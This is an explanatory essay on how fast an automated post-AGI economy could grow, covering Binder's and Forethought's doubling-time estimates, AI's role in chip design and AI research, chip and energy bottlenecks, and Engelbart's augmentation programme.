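Given these results, Binder's main figure of 0.59 looks optimistic for a clean economy. Binder allows for both poorer ores and the change of energy supply by doubling the capital needs of mines and wells, which lowers growth by only 0.09. In his own electrified cases, growth falls by three or four times as much. If construction delays reduced growth in those cases by the same proportion as in the main one, it would be about 0.4 a year and the economy would double in 1.6 to 1.8 years. In his later article, Binder similarly says that at today's production costs, an economy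 that gave up fossil fuels would have doubling times closer to two years than one.

Construction delays matter because a half-built factory ties up machines and materials without producing anything. Suppose that every machine in the two-industry economy with robots takes six months to install. The machines that enter service today left the factory half a year ago, when output was smaller, so the growth rate has to satisfy

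$$g + 0.1 = 0.87e^{-0.5g}$$

The growth rate falls from 0.77 to 0.56 per year, which raises the doubling time from 0.90 to 1.24 years. The loss is so large because a fast-growing economy would otherwise have used those machines to make more machines.

In Binder's main case, equipment waits a month on average and the materials in buildings wait six months. Materials go into a building gradually, so their average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month wait means the building takes a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, so a year is at the faster end of current practice. Robot crews working day and night might build faster. If the average wait for buildings were two years instead, and nothing else slowed the economy, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.49.

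### Getting there from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has far too many shops, offices and houses for rapid growth, and far too few machine tools.

Suppose the two-industry economy (without robots or delays) starts with 10 machines making machines and 90 making materials. It can make only 20 machines a year, of which 10 replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows at 10% a year, although the same recipes allow 90% with the right mix. If every new machine goes into machine-making, the economy reaches that mix after about 13 months. By then it has 161 machines, compared with 269 if it had started with the right mix. From then on it grows as fast as it would have with that start, but stays about seven months behind.

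In the second part of his series, Binder models this adjustment across 71 sectors of the real economy. An imaginary planner decides where to invest while keeping consumption at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already large and need a lot of capital to expand. Everything needs energy, so Binder treats utility output as the best single guide to the economy's size.

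Utilities double in 2.4 years if industry works emergency hours and construction has no delays. Realistic delays raise this to about four years, and Binder puts the next doubling of electricity generation at two more. If owners reinvest only half of output and new capital takes six months to enter service, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% hardly helps, because there is a limit to how fast the industries that make machinery can expand. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most, since most are already in use and some, such as houses, are poorly suited to industry.

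The transition would also need tens of millions of robots within a few years and hundreds of millions by the eighth year in Binder's model, compared with the roughly five million industrial robots now in factories. The model leaves out the period when investors are still deciding whether the technology works, and it assumes the planner never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would make mistakes, so four years is closer to a minimum for the first doubling than to an average.

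But slow or hesitant investment would mostly postpone growth. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13% of national output, roughly the share the United States spends on physical capital, the whole economy doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, it still doubles in about twelve years, because after a few years the automated sector's own growth far exceeds the outside investment.

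### Different ways of making things

So far the robots have worked in factories that engineers designed for people. In the third part of the series, Binder asks how much faster growth could be if owners changed their production methods, using only techniques that exist or once existed. He considers four changes:

- Owners stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments.
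- AI managers bring ordinary plants closer to the productivity of the best ones.
- Engineers build cheaper machines that wear out sooner.
- Factories use more labour and less machinery, because robot labour costs only about 8% of what human labour does.

A fast-growing economy has a very high interest rate, which favors short-lived machines. If output doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for nearly all of its life. Owners would do better to have two machines now that each last five years than one that lasts 30.

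Using the fastest demonstrated building times, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.68 a year at emergency hours. Removing things that only people need raises it to 0.88, and he is most confident about this step. All four changes together raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41. The sizes of the other three effects are uncertain because economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, but here the cost of labour falls by more than 90%.

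He also looks at input-output tables going back to 1947 and finds that older American methods would reproduce themselves faster if labour were free. On that assumption, the von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since then. For seventy years, engineers mostly raised output per worker by giving each worker more machinery. This made sense when labour was expensive, but it increased the capital required for each unit of output. If robot labour were cheap, an older kind of steel mill with many workers and simple equipment might be better.

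This finding complicates the argument for accelerating returns, because over this period better machines made a machine economy grow more slowly. But engineers were not trying to build machines that could reproduce quickly, so the record is weak evidence of what they could achieve if they tried.

When Binder lets each industry choose the best recipe from several decades and adds the first three changes, growth reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central estimate for all these methods is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He did not recalculate mining and energy costs for this range, though energy makes a large difference. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy production as the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

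Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its capital takes to produce as much of the industry's product as is needed, directly and through suppliers, to build that capital again. Neither the industry nor an economy that depends on it can grow faster per year than one divided by the payback time in years. For electricity from today's solar panels, he finds a payback time of 1.6 years if the whole economy runs on them, which limits growth to about 0.64 a year. The maximum growth rate for that economy is 0.48, compared with 1.15 for the present mix of energy. Most of what owners gained by removing offices and driver's cabs would go into building panels.

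Very different solar panels might remove this bottleneck. Today's panels are designed to last about 25 years outdoors, and most of their weight is for protection. Binder describes a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that would last a year. It would contain two very thin layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, and weigh about 100 grams per square metre. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make it. Counting the factories that would make the film, batteries and cables, and the delays in building those factories, he finds that the energy supply could double about every 16 days.

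The physics behind this design is sound, but nobody has built it. It needs perovskite cells that no company makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that lasts a year, though the catalyst has so far lasted hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also used an AI system to work out many of the component sizes and the lightest possible factories. Even if everything worked, the 16-day limit would apply only to the energy supply. Binder thinks chips and robots could be the tighter constraint, because their supply chains are much longer than that of plastic film.

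### Forethought's estimates

Writing for Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure with two much simpler methods. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

The first method is to calculate how long factories take to produce value equal to their own capital. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The published page gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions.) Dividing the capital by the yearly value gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar treat this as a doubling time, though if new capital went to work as soon as it was ready, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. They expect the gains from running day and night to outweigh the cost of robot labour, and better management by AI to make factories two to four times as productive,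 so they estimate a doubling time of about a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the doubling time from how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do work worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its cost in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owners expect to use that factory for many years. If the number of robots had to double every year, their earnings would have to cover the cost of new factories almost at once. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

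The three estimates are less independent than they seem. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing output with capital, and that method uses some of the same national accounts as Binder's own estimate. It counts only the capital inside manufacturing, while Binder also includes mines, power stations and other suppliers. His calculation is the strongest of the three, and the simpler ones mainly show that a doubling time near a year doesn't require exotic assumptions.

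Historical examples are slower. South Korea's stock of physical capital grew at about 13% a year, according to the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, fast enough to double in under six years. Binder's figure of 0.59 means growth of about 80% in a year. But Korean firms had to find and train a worker for every new machine, and a fully automated economy would not. Some individual products have come closer to Binder's rates. Davidson and Hadshar note that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled about every two years. Those industries were small enough to draw workers, materials and money from the rest of the economy, which the economy as a whole cannot do.

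Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster as robots move down their experience curve. To find an upper limit, they look at how fast organisms reproduce. Some bacteria double within hours but are too simple to build an industry. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions a population can double in days. Rats, which are stronger and more capable, take about six weeks. They conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*

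The animals show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but laboratory rats eat food that farmers have grown and factories have milled, so in factory terms their closure is low. A fairer comparison would include the field, the tractor and the power station, and would therefore depend again on how fast industry can copy itself. Binder's limits for the energy supply range from about ten days to a month across his solar designs, so doubling in weeks seems more plausible than doubling in days, unless something like atomically precise manufacturing becomes possible.

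Davidson and Hadshar also check whether sunlight would limit the number of robots before they could double this fast. Five percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as people have made so far. Extending the experience curves that far gives doubling times from a few days to less than a second. A factory cannot double in less than a second, so at least the steepest of these curves must flatten long before that point. The calculation shows only that lack of sunlight would probably not be the first limit.

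### What has to be true

These figures are rates that would be possible under stated conditions, not forecasts. The most important condition is that AGI already exists. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is Moorhouse's interview with Binder. Vasco Grilo, who reposted it, commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." Binder says that current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

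He argues that AGI would solve robotics too. Remote work already includes tasks such as mechanical engineering and animation, which need spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so an AI that could do every remote job should be able to operate a robot. People have also used remote-controlled machines for decades for skilled work such as surgery and handling radioactive material, which shows that a good controller can do a great deal with an ordinary machine. But those operators were experts working slowly on tasks that justified the expense, and a factory needs machines that make millions of cheap movements with very few faults. AGI would probably make such machines possible, though making them reliable might take years of practice in real factories. A few tasks that still needed people could also slow down the rest.

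The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* is more sceptical, arguing that rich economies find it hard to sustain growth of even 3% a year, so much higher rates should seem implausible. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation will come easily, but a weaker reason to doubt that fast growth would follow it, because economies achieved 3% when every new factory needed workers. The think tank also says that the world does not have enough of the resources it currently uses to reach 30 times today's GDP, which is only about five doublings. Binder agrees about oil, so the disagreement is over how easily industry could switch to other resources. His electrified cases suggest that it could, though growth would be slower.

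Owners also have to reinvest most of what they produce. Economists often model this choice with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

$$g = \frac{v - \rho}{\theta}$$

Here $v$ is the von Neumann growth rate, $\rho$ measures how much people discount the future, and $\theta$ measures how reluctant they are to consume less now in return for more later. The last row of Binder's table fits values of about 0.1 for $\rho$ and 1.5 for $\theta$. A discount rate of 10% a year is high, but people might reasonably discount the future that much if they thought war or another catastrophe could destroy their investments. A higher discount rate would slow growth further.

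Binder also uses a simpler rule, in which owners reinvest half of output. Output would then double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services that people consume. He considers half a cautious figure, because competition would push owners to reinvest more. If one of two equal countries saved everything and grew at 0.8 a year while the other saved half, the first would have more than twice the second's output after two years. This argument about competition is persuasive for rival armies and for companies fighting over a market. It would be weaker if governments taxed the automated sector heavily to support people who had lost their jobs, or if a few owners faced no serious rivals.

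Growth also depends on demand for what the machines eventually make. In von Neumann's model, most machines are used to make more machines, so growth can continue for some time without consumers, but investors build factories because they expect someone to want the products later. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. Demand for better houses and personal care could support several more. After ten doublings, output would be about a thousand times as large. Ordinary consumers seem unlikely to want that much, so growth on that scale would need some other purpose, such as an arms race or construction in space.

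Matching production to people's wishes could be difficult even before then. A reader of Forethought's podcast page points out that a very capable AI could work out how much wood and labour a table takes, but might not be able to work out how much each person wants one. Prices now reveal some of this, because what people will pay for something shows how much they want it. An automated economy could keep using prices if people still had money to spend. If most people lost their wages and received no other income, their wishes would have little effect on what the factories made, even though the factories could keep multiplying.

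## How computing and manufacture improve each other

Binder's main calculation leaves out better machines. For decades the chip industry has used its own chips to design the next generation, and AI now does part of the work at nearly every stage.

### One turn of the loop

To design a processor, engineers first use a specialised programming language to describe what its circuits should do. They spend much of the project checking this description, because a mistake that reaches the factory can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by several months. A high-end chip usually takes two to three years to get from first plans to volume production.

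AI can write this kind of code. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its AI agents had turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. That result came from simulation, and the processor was tiny by commercial standards. People still choose the overall architecture of commercial chips and decide when they have been tested enough, but that testing is often inadequate. In a 2024 survey for the software company Siemens EDA, only 14% of custom-chip projects produced a working chip at the first attempt, the lowest share the survey had recorded, and 75% ran late. Design tools had improved, but chip complexity had grown faster.

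Software then decides where on the silicon everything goes. The best-known study of AI at this step is *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google. They trained a system by trial and error on parts of Google's AI chips, then compared its layouts for new parts with those made by the company's engineers and by an established program. In under six hours, the system produced layouts that they judged as good as or better than the engineers' work, which could take months.

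Other specialists disputed this. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and a decades-old search algorithm often did better. Google's researchers replied that Cheng's group had used far less computing power and had skipped the training on earlier chips. That is a serious objection, because learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. But Google's strongest evidence comes from its own unpublished designs. The company says the system laid out 25 blocks of its 2024 AI chip with wires 6.2% shorter than in its engineers' layouts, up from 10 blocks and 3.2% a generation earlier. If so, the system makes the chips slightly better, and its larger benefit is saving engineers' time.

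Nvidia has a clearer case of chips improving their successors. In *PrefixRL* (2021), Rajarshi Roy, Jonathan Raiman and colleagues used Nvidia's processors to train an AI system that designs adders and similar arithmetic circuits. Its best adder took up 25% less area than one from a leading commercial tool and was just as fast. Nvidia says its next generation of processors contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way. But these circuits are only a small part of a processor, so the whole chip shrank by far less than 25%.

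Speeding up one step a lot often speeds up the whole process only a little. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes programs, tests them and keeps improving the best ones. It made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It also found a way to slightly simplify a circuit in a future Google chip.

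The finished layout goes onto masks, the patterned plates through which a lithography machine projects light onto silicon. Light blurs such small features, so software calculates how to distort the mask patterns to compensate. Nvidia said in 2024 that 350 of its systems could do this calculation as fast as 40,000 conventional ones, and that using an AI model to supply a good first guess doubles the speed again. These are a supplier's claims, though the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has adopted the software. But faster calculation does little to speed up building the lithography machines. The most advanced type, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, contains about 100,000 parts, and only the Dutch company ASML makes it.

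A silicon wafer then spends three to five months in the factory and goes through a thousand or more steps. Packaging and testing the finished chips takes about six more weeks. Overhead vehicles already carry the wafers. Software predicts how thick each layer will be, adjusts the machines between batches and checks for defects, while people maintain the equipment, track down unfamiliar faults and develop new processes. The memory maker Micron says that AI has brought new processes to full yield 25% sooner and raised output by 10%. Companies that install AI usually improve other things at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of these gains came from AI.

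*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, by Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research (2023), tested what people still contribute in a controlled study. Engineers and algorithms each had to find settings for a simulated etching machine that would produce a hole of a specified shape, while spending as little as possible on experiments. The engineers were better at getting roughly the right shape, and the algorithms were better at the final adjustments. Algorithms alone beat the best engineer in fewer than one attempt in twenty, but letting an expert start and an algorithm finish halved the cost. The algorithms had no prior knowledge of etching, so a modern AI system that had read the literature might make a better start.

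Finally, the chips go into data centres and run AI that helps to design more chips. The whole cycle of design, manufacture and installation takes about three years, so AI systems in 2026 are helping to design chips that will mostly enter service in 2028 or 2029. Chip companies release new products every year by running several design projects at once, but this does not reduce the time it takes for an improvement in one generation to help design the next.

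### Laboratories that run themselves

Better chips, batteries and solar panels also need new materials, and finding them takes laboratory work as well as computation. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates both. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Nathan Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in its first long run, which lasted 17 days. AI proposed recipes based on published papers, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted X-ray measurements of the products and revised the recipes that had failed.

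Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They found that the software had often misread the X-ray patterns. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the laboratory had probably made a known compound in which different atoms share positions at random, while the software reported a new compound with the same atoms in a regular order. The A-Lab's leaders answered that they had set out to show what a laboratory could do by itself, and that human experts could improve the analysis. The robots made samples quickly, but by Leeman's account the software could not correctly identify them at the same pace.

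Measured gains elsewhere are more modest. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adedire Adesiji and colleagues, 2025) surveyed published comparisons and found that, in the median case, an AI-guided laboratory needed a sixth as many experiments as a simple reference method, such as choosing them at random. Skilled chemists don't choose at random, so the advantage over them is probably smaller. But the survey counted experiments, not hours, and the time saved could be greater because robots can work all night.

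A far more striking result cannot be relied on. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Three loops with different delays

The steps from design software to data centre form several loops of different lengths. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, or, with robots, build more chip factories. They measure progress in each loop by effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power.

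| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research and engineering | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | All research and design at chipmakers and their suppliers | Months to adapt factories, and many more to make enough new chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
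| Chip production | All the work of building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

They expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in the same order. AI research would come first because AI companies can record their own researchers at work and train models on the results, and all of the work happens on computers. Chip development would come next because its specialists work at other companies, often pass on their knowledge through apprenticeship, and have to wait for physical experiments. Building and supplying factories would come last because it takes many kinds of manual work, and robotics has progressed slowly.

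The loops with longer delays are also the ones most likely to accelerate. A chip industry run by robots that copied themselves would already grow steadily, so any improvement in the robots would make its growth accelerate. For chip technology, the paper's estimate is based on the high returns to research implied by Moore's law, reduced because AI would add thinking but not laboratory equipment. The paper's estimate of the chance of acceleration is 75% for software and chip technology together. All these figures are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict.

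The estimates of how far each loop could go are even rougher. The software estimate assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10²⁹ calculations to train, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would be a 100,000-fold gain, and a further guess is that software could improve another ten-million-fold beyond the brain. The estimated gain for chips is a millionfold. A hundredfold is expected from roughly the present technology, and the rest would mean approaching the minimum energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information. Chip production could grow another billionfold if solar collectors in space captured all the Sun's output.

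The speed of growth depends heavily on delays. A 10⁵-fold increase in chip production is nearly 17 doublings, so if a factory took two years to build and each round doubled the number of factories, the increase would take 33 years. The authors expect AI to shorten the delays. They also mention a theoretical top speed at which effective compute for training would double about once a day, compared with about every three months recently. At that rate, the entire 10¹²-fold increase from software would take 40 days, less than half the time that one training run now takes. Progress could not get near that speed unless training became much shorter.

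In one scenario the authors find fairly plausible, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate. Progress begins at roughly the pace of the early 2020s and speeds up over the years as all three loops come into play. In another, software improves very quickly, perhaps a thousandfold, then slows until chips and factories catch up. The evidence so far fits the order of the three loops: the largest reported gains are in software, while AI saves chip designers time and helps a little in factories.

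### How much AI contributes to AI research

Most of the evidence about the software loop comes from AI companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's best model raised their output about fourfold, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* refers to earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

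Anthropic's tests of particular tasks are more informative about which parts of research AI can do:

- **Speeding up training code.** Claude has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 it achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.
- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. As Anthropic points out, it picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so 50% would not mean that Claude was as good as a researcher.
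- **Running a whole project.** The problem was whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

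In each case, somebody had already decided what counted as success or where to look. Anthropic says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. It also argues that most progress comes from trying many small improvements, which AI does well. This is reasonable, but somebody still has to notice when a whole line of small improvements is not producing useful results.

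In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's warnings that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks.

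In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That share must have started at 1% or less, so the increase shows how quickly OpenAI's researchers adopted the tools, but not how much they gained from using them.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI research as a whole is moving. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with a fourfold gain on individual tasks. If AI does 60% of a project four times as fast and the other 40% takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.8 times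 as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration, assuming the fourfold figure is correct. Claude's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below their threshold of 15%, which would have required about a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true shortfall is probably larger. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from a minor help to a major one, so the most recent points may have added more than 9% each.

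A loop could also pass the threshold and then stall if AI can improve only some of its parts. If two processes each use half the computing needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one, training will still need half as much computing as before even if the improved process needs none. Similarly, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI might also become much better at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up code, without becoming much better at running a factory. The software loop could then accelerate while physical production hardly changed.

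Outsiders can check very little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence, which depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. METR had much better access than outsiders usually get for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

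### Would chips hold everything else back?

Software research also depends on the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of its products, and the rest went into experiments. If more ideas need more experiments, a company with millions of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would soon have a long queue of experiments. Economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, but the results are inconclusive.

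An industrial explosion would need chips too, for its robots and automated managers. One reader commenting on Binder's first post suggested that advanced chips could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year with current technology. He did not expect this to prevent fairly fast growth, but he wanted the problem analysed separately.

Binder replied that his calculation was about an economy already organized to grow quickly. In such an economy, he said, chips make up a small part of the capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and owners can allow for long delivery times by building extra capacity early. He acknowledged that his model might miss a chip bottleneck within a larger industry. He also said that growth could slow sharply, though probably not for long, if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he had assumed.

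The reader was not persuaded because, in his view, the small share of capital does not show whether a lot of money can rapidly expand such a complicated industry. He added that the limit might appear at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another comment pointed out that EUV lithography might be hard to expand even if making older kinds of chip was not.

The number of chips needed gives some idea of who is right. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the AI chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million workers if software were as efficient as the brain. Binder's transition needs hundreds of millions of robots by its eighth year. Running 300 million would take 30 times as much computing power, or about five doublings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, and at that pace five doublings would take about three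 years. If each robot needed ten times as much computing power, reaching 300 million would take nearly two years longer. So chips need not delay Binder's transition much if their supply keeps doubling at this pace. That pace may not last, because some of the recent growth came from factories switching from phone and computer chips to AI chips, which they can do only once.

Lithography could slow the next few doublings. ASML sold about 250 EUV machines between 2018 and 2024, and its yearly sales hardly grew from 2021 to 2024, at 42, 40, 53 and 44 machines. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, rising to a little over 100 by 2030. Seventy new machines would enlarge the existing stock by less than a quarter in a year, far short of doubling it. Computing power can grow faster than the stock of machines, because newer machines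 process more wafers an hour and newer chips do more per wafer.

Chipmakers can make AI chips without EUV, but the chips are slower and use more energy per calculation. Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip of 2020, came from a process that used only the older kind of lithography. Its successor, made with EUV, did about three times as many calculations per second on a chip of similar size, and 1.8 times as many per unit of energy, though some of that improvement came from better design. If EUV machines ran short, the industry could therefore build more factories of the older type and more power stations. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would not stop growth, which supports Binder's view of the long run. The first several doublings, though, would depend on today's factories and suppliers, and I think his critic has the better case about that period.

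When demand for memory chips jumped, high prices changed who got the chips long before they led to much more production. In January 2026 the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55% to 60% in a single quarter. The memory that AI chips use takes about three times as much silicon per gigabyte, so manufacturers that switched to it had less ordinary memory to sell. Micron, meanwhile, expected its new factory in Idaho to make its first wafers only in mid-2027. Caution caused part of the shortage, because memory makers had cut investment after prices collapsed in 2023. An expansion planned in advance would have started earlier.

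Chips are sometimes ready before there is electricity to run them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had nowhere to plug them in. Around the same time, the turbine maker GE Vernova expected its orders and reservations for gas turbines to reach 80 gigawatts by the end of the year, about four years of production at the rate it planned for 2026. Data-centre owners can also use solar panels, batteries or smaller engines, and some do. But if a chip waits a year for power, the work it would have done on the next design is delayed by a year too.

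## Tools that make people more capable

People still make many of the decisions in chip design and manufacture, so better machines could also speed up the next round by making these people more capable. Computer scientists have pursued this kind of augmentation since the early 1960s.

### Engelbart's programme

Engelbart (1962), an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a detailed plan for making people more capable in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He treated a person and their aids as a single system. The aids are physical tools, language (including the concepts people think with), methods of work, and training in how to use the other three. Improving one usually means changing the others. Engelbart doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness, and expected improving the whole system to bring gains comparable to those in personal travel since the days of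 horses and sailing boats.

He gave the example of an architect designing a house on a computer screen three feet across. The computer draws the excavation, shows the building from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Design software now does nearly all of this.

Engelbart wanted to augment computer programmers first. It is easy to test whether a program works, so researchers could measure the benefit. The research also needed a lot of programming, so every improvement would help the researchers make the next one. This is a feedback loop that runs through people, and Engelbart later called it bootstrapping.

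Thirty years later, in *Toward High-Performance Organizations* (1992), Engelbart divided an organisation's activity into three levels. Level A is its ordinary work, such as making cars. Level B improves that work, for example by shortening the time it takes to develop a new model. Level C improves the way the organisation makes improvements, perhaps by running better pilot projects. He wrote that investing in A gives a single boost, investing in B raises the rate at which A improves, and investing in C allows that rate to keep rising.

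Suppose an organisation produces 100 units a year. An investment in A might raise that to 110. One in B might add 10 units every year, bringing output to 200 after ten years. One in C might make the yearly gain itself grow (10 units, then 20, then 30), bringing output to 650 after ten years. Even this growth is slower than exponential in the long run, because its yearly rate peaks at 25% in the fourth and fifth years and falls to 10% by the twentieth. To keep growth exponential, the people working on C would have to become more productive in step with everyone else. Engelbart's plan allows for this, because levels B and C use their own results, but he never published a measurement of how strong the effect was.

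His laboratory did use its own tools every day. In December 1968 he demonstrated them in San Francisco for 90 minutes, editing text on a screen, following links between documents and working on a shared page with a colleague about 30 miles away. He used a mouse, which his group had invented, in one hand and a keyset in the other. The keyset had five keys, which he pressed in combinations, like piano chords, to enter text and commands. *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* notes that the keyset never became as popular as the mouse.

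A mouse takes minutes to learn and a keyset much longer, which is probably one reason only the mouse spread. Engelbart's methods of work and his level C mostly failed to spread too. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, says he considered bootstrapping his most important achievement. Its *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* says research and markets took "a very different trajectory" and fell far short of what he had shown to be possible. That may be true, but few organisations have tried the whole programme, and one very inventive laboratory can't show whether its success came from the method or the people.

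### Whether AI makes programmers faster

Augmentation can speed up the larger loop only if it helps the people who improve machines finish more work, not just keeps them busier. Programmers are again the best test, because they took up AI early and because chip design, factory control and most research depend on software.

The most careful measurement of speed found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most expected to take no more than a few hours, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because they defined the tasks beforehand, splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code could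 not make AI look better.

In METR's study, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and even afterwards believed they had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. The sample was small, and the developers knew their large, demanding projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from help than most. Fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. But the gap between what they believed and what METR measured is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI helps them, such as Anthropic's poll of its own staff.

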